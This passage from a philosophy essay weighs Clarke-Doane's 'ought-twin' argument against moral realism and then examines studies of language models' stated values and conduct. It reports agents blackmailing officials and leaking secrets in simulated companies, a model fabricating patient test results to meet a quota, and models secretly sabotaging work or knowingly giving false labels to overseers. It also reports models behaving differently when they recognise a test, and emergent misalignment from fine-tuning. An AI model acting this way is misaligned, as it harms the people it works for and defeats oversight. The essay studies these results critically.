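2. It also knows that it ought-twin not to push him. This doesn't contradict what it already knew, because ought and ought-twin are different properties.

3. It can't both push him and not push him, so it has to decide which property to go by.

4. Neither fact makes this decision for it. It ought to go by what it ought to do, but it ought-twin to go by what it ought-twin to do.

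5. So knowing that it ought to push the man does not settle whether to push him.

Someone might object that this knowledge does settle what to do for an agent that has never heard of ought-twin. Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, replies that in logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows when we add another. So if knowing that we ought to push the man settled whether to push him, it would still do so after we learned about ought-twin. But this reply assumes that settling what to do is like proving a theorem. A timetable can settle when to leave for the station, and news of a strike can reopen the question. Perhaps knowing what we ought to do likewise settles what to do until we learn of a serious rival. Even so, the objection wouldn't help much with a superintelligent machine, which would probably know about the rivals.

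### Williamson's realism

Clarke-Doane's 2026 comments apply the argument to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks that moral language often states truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that we know many of them. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), Williamson supports this with a general theory that almost any description, however contrived, corresponds to a property. On this theory, "wrong" corresponds to a property just as "square" does.

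Williamson also discusses two communities with different attitudes, one that uses "good" to refer to a property N and another that uses it to refer to a different property, N*. "Good = N" is then true when the first community says it, and "good = N*" is true when the second does. Sharon Street had argued against realists that nothing independent of both communities' attitudes would make one sense of "good" better than the other. Williamson answered that both communities could still be stating truths that don't depend on their minds.

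Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson about this and accepts that this kind of realism is true. He calls it "cheap" because it follows from a general view about properties. But he thinks that realists wanted moral facts to settle what to do, and these facts don't. People on the two planets could agree about everything that is good and everything that is good-twin, and one group would still push the man while the other left him alone. Clarke-Doane adds that knowing what anyone's words refer to wouldn't settle it either. An expert who knew exactly what "ought" meant in every language could not tell us whether to push the man just by telling us what the word meant.

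### Which twins matter

If properties are as plentiful as Williamson thinks, most alternatives to ought are silly. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, defines one he calls ought+. We ought+ to do everything we ought to do except help people across the street on Thursdays. If an old man needs help crossing on a Thursday, the existence of ought+ gives us no reason to hesitate. An opponent of Clarke-Doane could say that the existence of ought-twin gives us no reason to hesitate either.

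Eklund therefore thinks that an alternative matters only if a word for it could have the same normative role as "ought", that is, be used in the same way to decide what to do and to criticise people who don't do it. The word must have this role because of what it means, not just because its users believe, for instance, that whatever maximises happiness is right. If ought-twin passes this test, it seems dogmatic to insist on following ought just because it is ours.

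Perhaps no alternative passes the test. If a word's normative role fixes what it refers to, then people who use "ought" as we do are talking about what we ought to do, and those on the other planet are mistaken about the footbridge. Eklund (2026) doubts this in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*. Leading theories of what moral words refer to also rely on other things, such as what causes people to use them. It also seems mysterious how a word's power to guide action could determine which acts it applies to. And even if normative role does fix reference, a more exotic community might live by concepts that match none of ours, and we could still wonder whether to adopt them.

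### Agents that are moved by their judgements

Externalists already think that a person can know what she ought to do and have no motivation to do it, so they may find nothing new in the argument. Clarke-Doane replies that it concerns deliberation, not motivation. A machine could be equally inclined to do whatever it ought to do and whatever it ought-twin to do. On the footbridge, it would have a motive to push the man and a motive not to, but it would not yet have decided. Even people with only one strong motive may not have decided to act on it. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, observes that weak-willed people can be motivated to do something they have decided not to do.

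Eklund asks what completes a deliberation. If it takes motivation to act, externalists already agree that no conclusion about what we ought to do is enough. If it takes only reaching the last conclusion in our reasoning, then "I ought to push him" could be that conclusion, even if there are twins. Clarke-Doane holds that deliberation ends in an intention. This seems enough to show that the argument isn't just about motivation, because a machine can have motives on both sides but can't sensibly intend both to push the man and not to push him. Eklund is right that externalists can also distinguish concluding that one ought to act from deciding to act, but Clarke-Doane adds that an agent could fail to decide without being indifferent, weak-willed or confused.

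### Whether ought is more natural than ought-twin

A realist might say that ought is special because it is more natural than ought-twin, meaning that it better marks a real division in the world. Being gold, for example, is a more natural property than being either gold or a Tuesday. If that were true of ought, perhaps we should go by it.

Clarke-Doane replies that "natural" is either descriptive or normative. If it is descriptive, it has no bearing on what to do. He borrows Eklund's example of two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. One community happens to like foods that contain a particular chemical element, so its word refers to a more natural property, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste. If "natural" is normative, ought-twin may not be natural, but it can be natural-twin, and we have to decide again which to go by.

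The example about taste makes the descriptive half of this reply convincing. The normative half repeats the original argument with a new word, so it will convince only people who already accept that argument. *How to choose normative concepts* similarly argues that even if some normative concepts had a special status, we would still face the practical question of which to use.

### If there are no twins

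A realist could also reject Williamson's view that properties are plentiful, and say that goodness exists but good-twin doesn't. Clarke-Doane finds this awkward, since it supposes that the world contains very few properties and that goodness is one of them. He also thinks it wouldn't help, because we could still ask whether to go by goodness at all. He quotes Simon Blackburn: "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."

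Sarah McGrath, who commented on *Morality and Mathematics* in the journal *Analysis*, suggested that goodness may have no near-copies, as some philosophers believe of consciousness. Clarke-Doane answers with the example of a drowning child. To decide to help, we need to know that the child is drowning, that we can help and that the child will die if we don't, but not that helping would be good. Someone who stopped to check whether it would be good would have what Bernard Williams called one thought too many. So it makes sense to decide what to do without consulting goodness, and we can therefore ask whether to consult it, even if it has no near-copies.

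This reply is weaker than the one about naturalness. The drowning child case shows that we can sometimes decide what to do without first knowing what is good, but it doesn't show that this knowledge would leave the decision open. We can often tell roughly what time it is without a clock, but looking at one may still settle it. When ought-twin counts against pushing the man, we can see what someone might be undecided about. If a woman knows that she ought to save the child, and nothing like ought-twin counts against it, it is harder to see what she still has to decide.

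McGrath also suggested that we might decide what to do directly from facts like the child's danger. Ethical theories would then explain why an act is the thing to do, but we wouldn't have to consult them before deciding. Clarke-Doane objects that this would make ethics no more practical than psychology.

### Whether the two questions are really one

Perhaps asking whether to push the man is the same as asking whether we ought to push him, so that knowing the answer to one is knowing the answer to the other. Clarke-Doane asks what it would mean for this knowledge to settle what to do. If settling is a factual relation between knowledge and decisions, there is also an alternative relation, settling-twin, and we have to choose between the two. If calling the matter settled instead expresses a commitment to act, then the commitment closes the question rather than the knowledge, as he has argued.

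Nobody cares about ought+, and the idea of settling-twin is likewise hard to take seriously without a reason to care about it. The other half of the reply is better, and it leads to a disagreement about what it takes to accept that one ought to do something.

Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, suggests that anyone who understands "ought" and accepts "I ought to push him" must already intend to push him, except in cases of conflict or weakness of will. If news of the other planet makes us hesitate, we are reconsidering whether we ought to push the man, rather than being certain that we ought to and undecided only about whether to do it. Most people would probably describe their hesitation this way. But if accepting an "ought" requires an intention, the machine could know which acts our word applies to and still lack that intention, just as it could if moral judgements were plans.

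McGrath offered a different argument that facts can settle practical questions. Facts about what will happen surely settle what to expect. If we know that it will rain tomorrow, we don't also have to decide whether to expect rain. Darwall relied on a similar point when he contrasted belief with action.

Clarke-Doane denies that facts settle even which inferences to make. In some systems of logic, a statement can be both true and false. Suppose that P is both, and that Q is only false. Then P and "if P, then Q" both count as true but Q doesn't, so we can't rely on the usual inference to Q. Someone who accepts P and "if P, then Q" can therefore wonder whether to reason by ordinary logic or by this alternative, and adding another premise won't settle the choice. Clarke-Doane concludes that settling a question is always something an agent does.

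This is consistent, but if facts never settle anything, not even what weather to expect, then moral facts are no worse off than meteorological ones. Clarke-Doane can say that we want more from ethics than from meteorology, because we ask what we ought to do in order to act. But a realist might be content for moral facts to settle what to do as firmly as facts about tomorrow's weather settle what to expect.

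### If the remaining question has no true answer

If no fact about what we ought to do settles what to do, we might look for some other fact that does. Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, thinks there isn't one. On this view, we answer the question of what to do by forming an intention, and intentions aren't true or false. Risberg takes this idea from Gibbard, who thinks that to ask what we ought to do is simply to ask what to do. Risberg separates the two questions, so there can be objective truths about what we ought to do even though no truth answers the question of what to do.

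Risberg supports this with everyday cases. Suppose a woman morally ought to give up a well-paid job to look after her brother, but ought to keep it for her own good. She may know both facts and still ask which to act on. The answer can't be that she morally ought to do what she morally ought to do, since she knew that already. People also ask, "I don't know what I ought to do, so what ought I to do now?" If "ought" meant the same thing both times, they would have answered their question before asking it. Risberg thinks the best explanation of why these cases puzzle us in the same way is that a practical question remains in all of them.

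Eklund objects that if ought can have a twin, then "what to do" might have one too. Pushing the man could be "what to do" while leaving him alone is "what to do-twin", and the same problem would arise. Eklund sees one way to avoid this, by saying that the question is settled only when someone decides to act. Clarke-Doane and Risberg can accept this, since both say that an intention settles the question. If the machine decides to push the man and does so, an alternative notion of deciding won't change what it did.

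It is less certain that any question remains, and Eklund points out that it is hard to say what the question would be. If we ask which concept we ought to use, the answer is obviously "ought", just as the people on the other planet ought-twin to use "ought-twin". If we ask which concept leads to more happiness, we have changed the subject. Eklund suspects that there may be no further question, only what we ought to do and what we ought-twin to do, with nothing in the world to favour either. He thinks this should trouble only realists who want reality itself to favour what is good, and he argues that treating moral judgements as attitudes would not give them what they want.

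None of this implies that every answer is acceptable. Clarke-Doane says in *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology* that we settle such questions by practical reasoning, which involves more than reasoning about facts.

### A true definition among other true beliefs

The paperclip machine believes that good is F, just as it believes that copper melts at 1,085 °C. It could have a word, "clip-good", for whatever leads to the most paperclips. If a community of such machines used this word to guide and criticise one another's conduct, clip-good might pass Eklund's test and be a real rival to good. Each machine would know that it ought to produce F and that it "ought-clip" to produce paperclips. It could act on what it ought-clip to do without having overlooked any fact about goodness.

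The machine would still be doing what it ought not to do. Clarke-Doane takes for granted that we really ought to do what we ought to do, and so does the machine, if it accepts our definition. It also doesn't follow from the argument that the machine will choose paperclips. A machine that was considering for the first time which of these concepts to live by might choose good, but knowing what is good would not have settled the choice. If Eklund is right that there is no further question, the machine will follow whichever concept already guides its actions.

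In the worked example of an agent that cared about both good and paperclips, the weight w settled how the agent chose between them, and learning the definition did not change w. Designers who set w to 1 would have settled the practical question in favour of good over clip-good before the agent learned anything about F.

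## What language models say is right and what they do

A language model is a computer system that has learned from a very large number of examples to produce text. Companies train these models further to answer questions and to work as agents that can send emails, edit files and run programs. A model can write that fraud is wrong, and it can also commit fraud if it has access to a company's accounts. Researchers can therefore compare what a real machine writes about right and wrong with what it does.

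Nobody has a definition of good that we know to be true, so none of these models has accepted one. The experiments mostly concern the link between moral judgement and motive. As with the studies of people, a model that calls an act wrong and does it anyway is a counterexample to strong internalism only if its statement expresses a moral judgement and it has no motive at all to avoid the act.

### Stated values and choices

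In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as equality, loyalty and social power. Each question specified a country and an area of life, such as work in India. Separately, they showed the models two ways of behaving, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it, and asked them to choose. GPT-4o's choice contradicted its stated view in 14% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 19%, with the other models in between. For instance, a model that rejected social power at work in India chose to make its team's decisions and hold everyone to its timetable.

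The models agreed with most of the values, so many of their statements and choices would have matched by chance. Shen and colleagues therefore also used a score that depends on how well the two match in the minority of cases where a model rejects a value. Random answers would score about 0.3. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.18.

Some of the mismatches are not contradictions. One model endorsed loyalty in American religious life but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, which a loyal church member might also do.

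Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared ten language models with 47 people. Each filled in a questionnaire about ten kinds of value, including benevolence, security, pleasure and power, then chose among four responses to dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. The models were only slightly less consistent than the people. The correlation between the values they claimed and the values their choices expressed was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be a perfect match.

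Valuing something in general is different from judging whether a particular act is right. A man may value pleasure highly and still advise a stranger in debt not to go on holiday. All ten models also favoured the same values in their choices, in almost the same proportions as the average person. Perhaps the responses for some values were better advice than the others.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that models' stated values predicted their later choices much better when the models could give a neutral answer about their values. When they could also answer "depends" in particular cases, many did so consistently, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which how consistent a model's values appeared also depended on the method of asking.

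All these studies compare one written answer with another, and neither answer has any effect. Tests of agents are more informative because an agent's choices have effects, at least inside a simulation.

### Agents that do what they call wrong

The AI company Anthropic tested agents in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers gave models from several developers a harmless business goal at an imaginary company, with access to email and sensitive information, and then created a conflict, for example by having the company change direction. In some runs, models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material to competitors. But the same models do well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgement.

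*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes what models often wrote before resorting to blackmail. In one version of the test, the model has the goal of serving American interests and learns that Kyle, a man who plans to shut it down, is having an affair. One model wrote that using this information "could be considered blackmail", but it called the situation an ethical grey area, not a clear wrong, and said that its goal came first and the stakes were high. A person who reasoned like this would be making an excuse, and a strong internalist could say that the person never quite judged the act to be wrong.

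*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 40 tasks in which breaking a rule would help to meet a target, and asked models directly whether their own conduct had been unethical. In one task, the model recruits patients for a clinical trial. Its instructions tell it to recruit only patients who meet the medical criteria, but the user says it must invite at least 50 a day to save the trial from cancellation. Only 30 of the 55 patients qualify. MiniMax M2.7 wrote, without evidence, that the other 25 patients' test results might be data entry errors, and replaced them with results that would pass.

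Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 63% of its runs. Nine of the twelve models committed them in at least a quarter of their runs. Each task had one version that demanded a result and a milder one that only mentioned what depended on the result. In 30 cases, a model broke the rules in the milder version but not in the one that demanded the result.

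Li and colleagues then gave each model the records of its own runs to judge. The models judged their conduct unethical in 247 of the 298 runs that contained serious violations (83%), with rates ranging from 61% for gpt-oss-20b to 96% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. The models could usually recognise such acts as wrong, but had still committed them.

This does not show a machine judging an act to be wrong while doing it. The models made their judgements afterwards, with the whole record and a scoring guide that described intentional violations. During the clinical trial task, MiniMax M2.7 described its changes as corrections. People, too, sometimes realise only later that they were deceiving themselves. The models may also have been reporting what the scoring guide counted as unethical, as Hare thought amoralists report what other people call wrong. Li and colleagues also relied on models, without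 human checks, to decide which runs contained violations.

Small changes in context made a large difference. In two tasks that involved checking whether experimental results met a statistical threshold, the models committed serious violations in 67% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 5% when preparing an application to renew a grant. A steady motive to report results honestly would not produce such different rates, though a weak motive that some situations overcome might.

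### What newer models do

Newer models do much better on the original blackmail test. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on it, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail test and a corporate espionage test with several models, and no model took the harmful action in any of the 48 runs. The paper calls for harder and less public tests, which seems right, since a model could learn to behave well in a famous scenario without behaving well elsewhere.

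A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail rose from zero to about 7% after researchers suppressed the internal signs that it had recognised a test.

Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misconduct in simulated tasks. Models that helped users do harm had generally failed to notice the harm, while models that acted against their instructions had typically recognised a harm and objected to it. Some secretly interfered with work they thought was wrong instead of openly refusing it. Some Claude models, assigned to label other models' conduct, knowingly gave false labels because accurate ones would have helped train away refusals they considered right.

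A model that acts on its moral statements is nearly the opposite of an amoralist, but its conduct may still be dangerous. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, so their results don't show how common such failures are. A model's written reasoning may also misdescribe what caused it to act.

### Definitions in prompts and definitions learned in training

An engineer could put the definition "good = F" in a model's prompt, the text it reads before it responds. The model could then use the definition for that task, but the numbers inside it that determine how it responds would stay the same, so someone would have to supply the definition again next time. The engineer could instead train the model on the definition. Training changes those numbers, so the model might then use the definition without being given it again.

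Suppose a hospital prompts its language model with a definition of good as F and an instruction to do what is good. If the model then pursues F, it may only be following the instruction, as it would if told to order paperclips. In that case, the definition specifies what to pursue, but the motive comes from a tendency to follow instructions that the model learned in earlier training. A better test would give the model the definition without any instruction to act on it, and check whether the model gave up something else for F. Even if it did, it might already have had a tendency to do whatever it considered good, like the agent that desired the good as such before it learned what goodness was.

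Models can apply a value from a prompt fairly well. Huang and colleagues told four models to choose the response that best expressed a given value, and the models were right 89% of the time. When told to answer as a person who strongly held that value, they did slightly worse. The largest fall was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Huang and colleagues think models resist playing such a role. Another possible explanation is that a person who strongly values achievement might still sensibly put a sick child before her career. Huang and colleagues did not ask the models to accept the value as their own in either test.

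Training doesn't guarantee that a model will accept the definition either. The model might learn "good = F" as a fact about what some philosophers think, or learn to recite it on request. Training also doesn't necessarily create a motive. In the worked example of the agent that cared about both good and paperclips, learning the definition changed the agent's probabilities but not the weight w. Training a language model could change something like the probabilities, something like w, or both, and the engineer would have to observe how the model behaves to find out which.

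### Training that makes models behave badly

Fine-tuning, which is additional training on a smaller set of examples, can have unintended effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o behaved badly in many unrelated ways after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not cause it.

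In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether what models say changes along with what they do. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the damage by fine-tuning the models on correct answers or secure code.

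At each stage, the models received 320 requests likely to provoke harmful replies. They were also asked what they would prefer to do, for instance when an action might harm someone as a side effect, and to rate themselves as harmless or harmful, good or evil, and so on. In one version of the self-rating, a model had to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was good and in another if it was evil.

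The original models scored close to zero on all three measures, where 1 is the most harmful. The table gives their average scores after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Measure | Wrong trivia | Then correct trivia | Insecure code | Then secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated preference for harm | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Rating of itself as harmful | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

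The models' statements became worse along with their conduct, but their judgments of what was right may not have changed. Asking a model what it would prefer doesn't test whether it judges harm to be wrong. The models also rated themselves closer to evil after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had taught them that cruelty was good, they could have been cruel and still rated themselves good. They were a little like Eugenie, who went on calling debauchery wicked after she had taken it up.

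Another explanation is that fine-tuning led the models to write as a villain would. Villains in stories often announce that they are evil, and a model could imitate both their speech and their conduct without making any judgement. The close connection between what the models say and what they do would then come from the character they imitate.

When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the models on correct trivia answers, the models' statements improved much more than their conduct. Their stated preference for harm almost disappeared, but their score for harmful replies fell only to 0.43. This score counted the worst of ten replies to each request, which makes the models look worse than an average would, but the original models had scored only 0.07 on the same measure. What the retrained models said about themselves was therefore too optimistic, especially for the smaller models.

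In other cases, a little retraining corrects bad conduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training GPT-4o on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the bad conduct that training on insecure code had produced. But good conduct can be just as easy to undo. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models that differed in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Some misbehaved much less than others at first, but all four misbehaved after fine-tuning on any of three harmful sets of examples.

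### Training on reasons for good conduct

Anthropic has also tried to improve models by training them on the reasons for behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behavior, using about 10,000 simulated situations in which a model could have reached its goal by unethical means and didn't. These situations closely resembled the researchers' tests, which gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. But misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

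They then tried to produce better examples. While Claude was writing its responses, they added instructions to its prompt, such as one saying it was deeply opposed to deception. They removed these instructions before training, so that the model would learn to respond as if it had read them. In the new examples, the model still behaved well but said more about its ethical reasons. Training on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3%.

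Training on advice worked even better. In these examples the user, rather than the model, faces a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve a reasonable goal, and the model discusses what the user should do. This training reduced misconduct to about 1%, the same result as training on 28 times as much text in which the model itself faced the temptation.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice with the help of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. It drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without the rewriting, misconduct after training was 19%. So even before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 could give good advice about other people's dilemmas when it had the constitution to consult, though as an agent it sometimes resorted to blackmail. Training it on its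 own advice brought its conduct much closer to that advice.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a machine that learns what is good and then does it. But the training may not have worked by improving the model's understanding. It made the model more likely to write like a thoughtful, honest adviser, and a model that writes that way will seldom go on to blackmail someone. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when a test gave it a different name, so its good conduct seems to have depended partly on being in the role of Claude.

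In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers were concerned that a model might memorise the constitution without following it. But the models that remembered it best also tended to answer open questions in keeping with it and to do better on the blackmail test. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had partly internalised the constitution. This evidence is not conclusive, because training on more of the documents might have improved each measure for a separate reason.

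The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. To that extent they were like the historian who reports that a sect considers fasting good without sharing that view. Kutasov and colleagues still found this difference in Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version of its document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI similarly wants its models to understand human intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes OpenAI as saying that its current models don't yet fully meet this description and that it is exploring new training methods to help them internalise the principles.

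OpenAI hopes to make its models faithful to human intent, which is different from giving them a desire for the good as such. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling this faithfulness "the foundation of this approach". If a model with this motive learned that good is F, it would have a reason to pursue F mainly when people wanted that.

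### Whether training can produce almost any goal

Dung supports the orthogonality thesis by pointing out that reinforcement learning can make a system good at earning almost any reward, however pointless. This is relevant to commercial language models, which Dung notes are also trained this way after they have learned from text.

Reinforcement learning could also teach moral knowledge without any moral motive. If engineers reward a system only for correct answers on an ethics exam, it might learn to say exactly what is good without ever receiving a reward for doing good.

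Dung doubts that just any reward could produce the abilities of a superintelligence, and he acknowledges that a system can't learn from a reward it hardly ever receives. He also cites an argument that systems that have learned only from examples of correct answers can't have goals. If so, reinforcement learning would be a poor guide to those systems.

The argument also assumes that the reward determines the system's goal. Dung uses a modest notion of a goal, on which a system has one if it behaves in certain patterns. But a system rewarded for polite answers might come to aim at politeness, at pleasing people or at the reward itself, and these might require different actions in a new situation. Fine-tuning on wrong trivia answers also had effects far beyond the examples, though it is not reinforcement learning. So even if engineers can train a system with almost any reward, they may not be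 able to give it almost any goal they choose.

Language models also begin reinforcement learning with tendencies picked up from text. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on the constitution survived later reinforcement learning. But the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the study did not test what would happen if a model got more reward for behaving badly. They explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. Rewarding a model for bad behaviour could also test Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. If he is right, a model that learned to ignore people's suffering for a reward should also become worse at solving other problems.

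### Whether a model's statements are moral judgements

A model that writes "blackmail is wrong" may be expressing a judgement, playing a character, or producing the sentence that people usually write in that context. Lu denies that current language models reason morally. Lu proposes that an AI system has an ethics of its own only if it can work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks that current models only predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and cannot work out which principles they should follow.

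But predicting tokens may not rule out moral reasoning. A model also writes a computer program one token at a time, and the program may work because the model has solved the problem correctly. Lu's requirement that the system intend to act on its principles can't help us choose between internalism and externalism. If a system needs moral intentions before we credit it with moral views, then a system that isn't motivated to act on its principles can't have moral views, whatever the experiments find. Lu offers the three conditions only as a working threshold and does not use them to settle this dispute.

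A fairer test of acceptance would not look at conduct. Researchers could check whether a model gives the same answer when they change the wording or the model's name, and whether it applies the answer correctly to unfamiliar cases. They could also check whether it keeps to the answer when a user objects without a good reason, and whether it revises its other opinions to fit. A model that passed would accept "good = F" much as it accepts that copper melts at 1,085 °C. An externalist could call this a moral judgement, but a strong internalist would still want to know whether it came with a motive.

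Current models would probably get mixed results. They can recognise most of their own violations, but what they say about values depends on how the question is asked, and the views they state as their own don't always match those they attribute to Claude. A strong internalist can therefore reasonably doubt that the models in the simulated tasks had really judged their conduct to be wrong. She can also say that they had some motive to behave well, but it was too weak. Even Grok 4.20 avoided serious violations in more than a third of its runs.

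Successful training is not good evidence for strong internalism either. Kutasov and colleagues brought Claude Sonnet 4's conduct closer to its moral statements by carefully choosing training examples. This shows that engineers can create a link between moral judgement and conduct, but not that every moral judgement must have one. A strong internalist might reply that the training gave the model its first real moral judgements, along with the motive to act on them. But the model had itself written the advice it was trained on, so it could already work out what other people ought to do, and that ability had not reliably kept it from blackmail.
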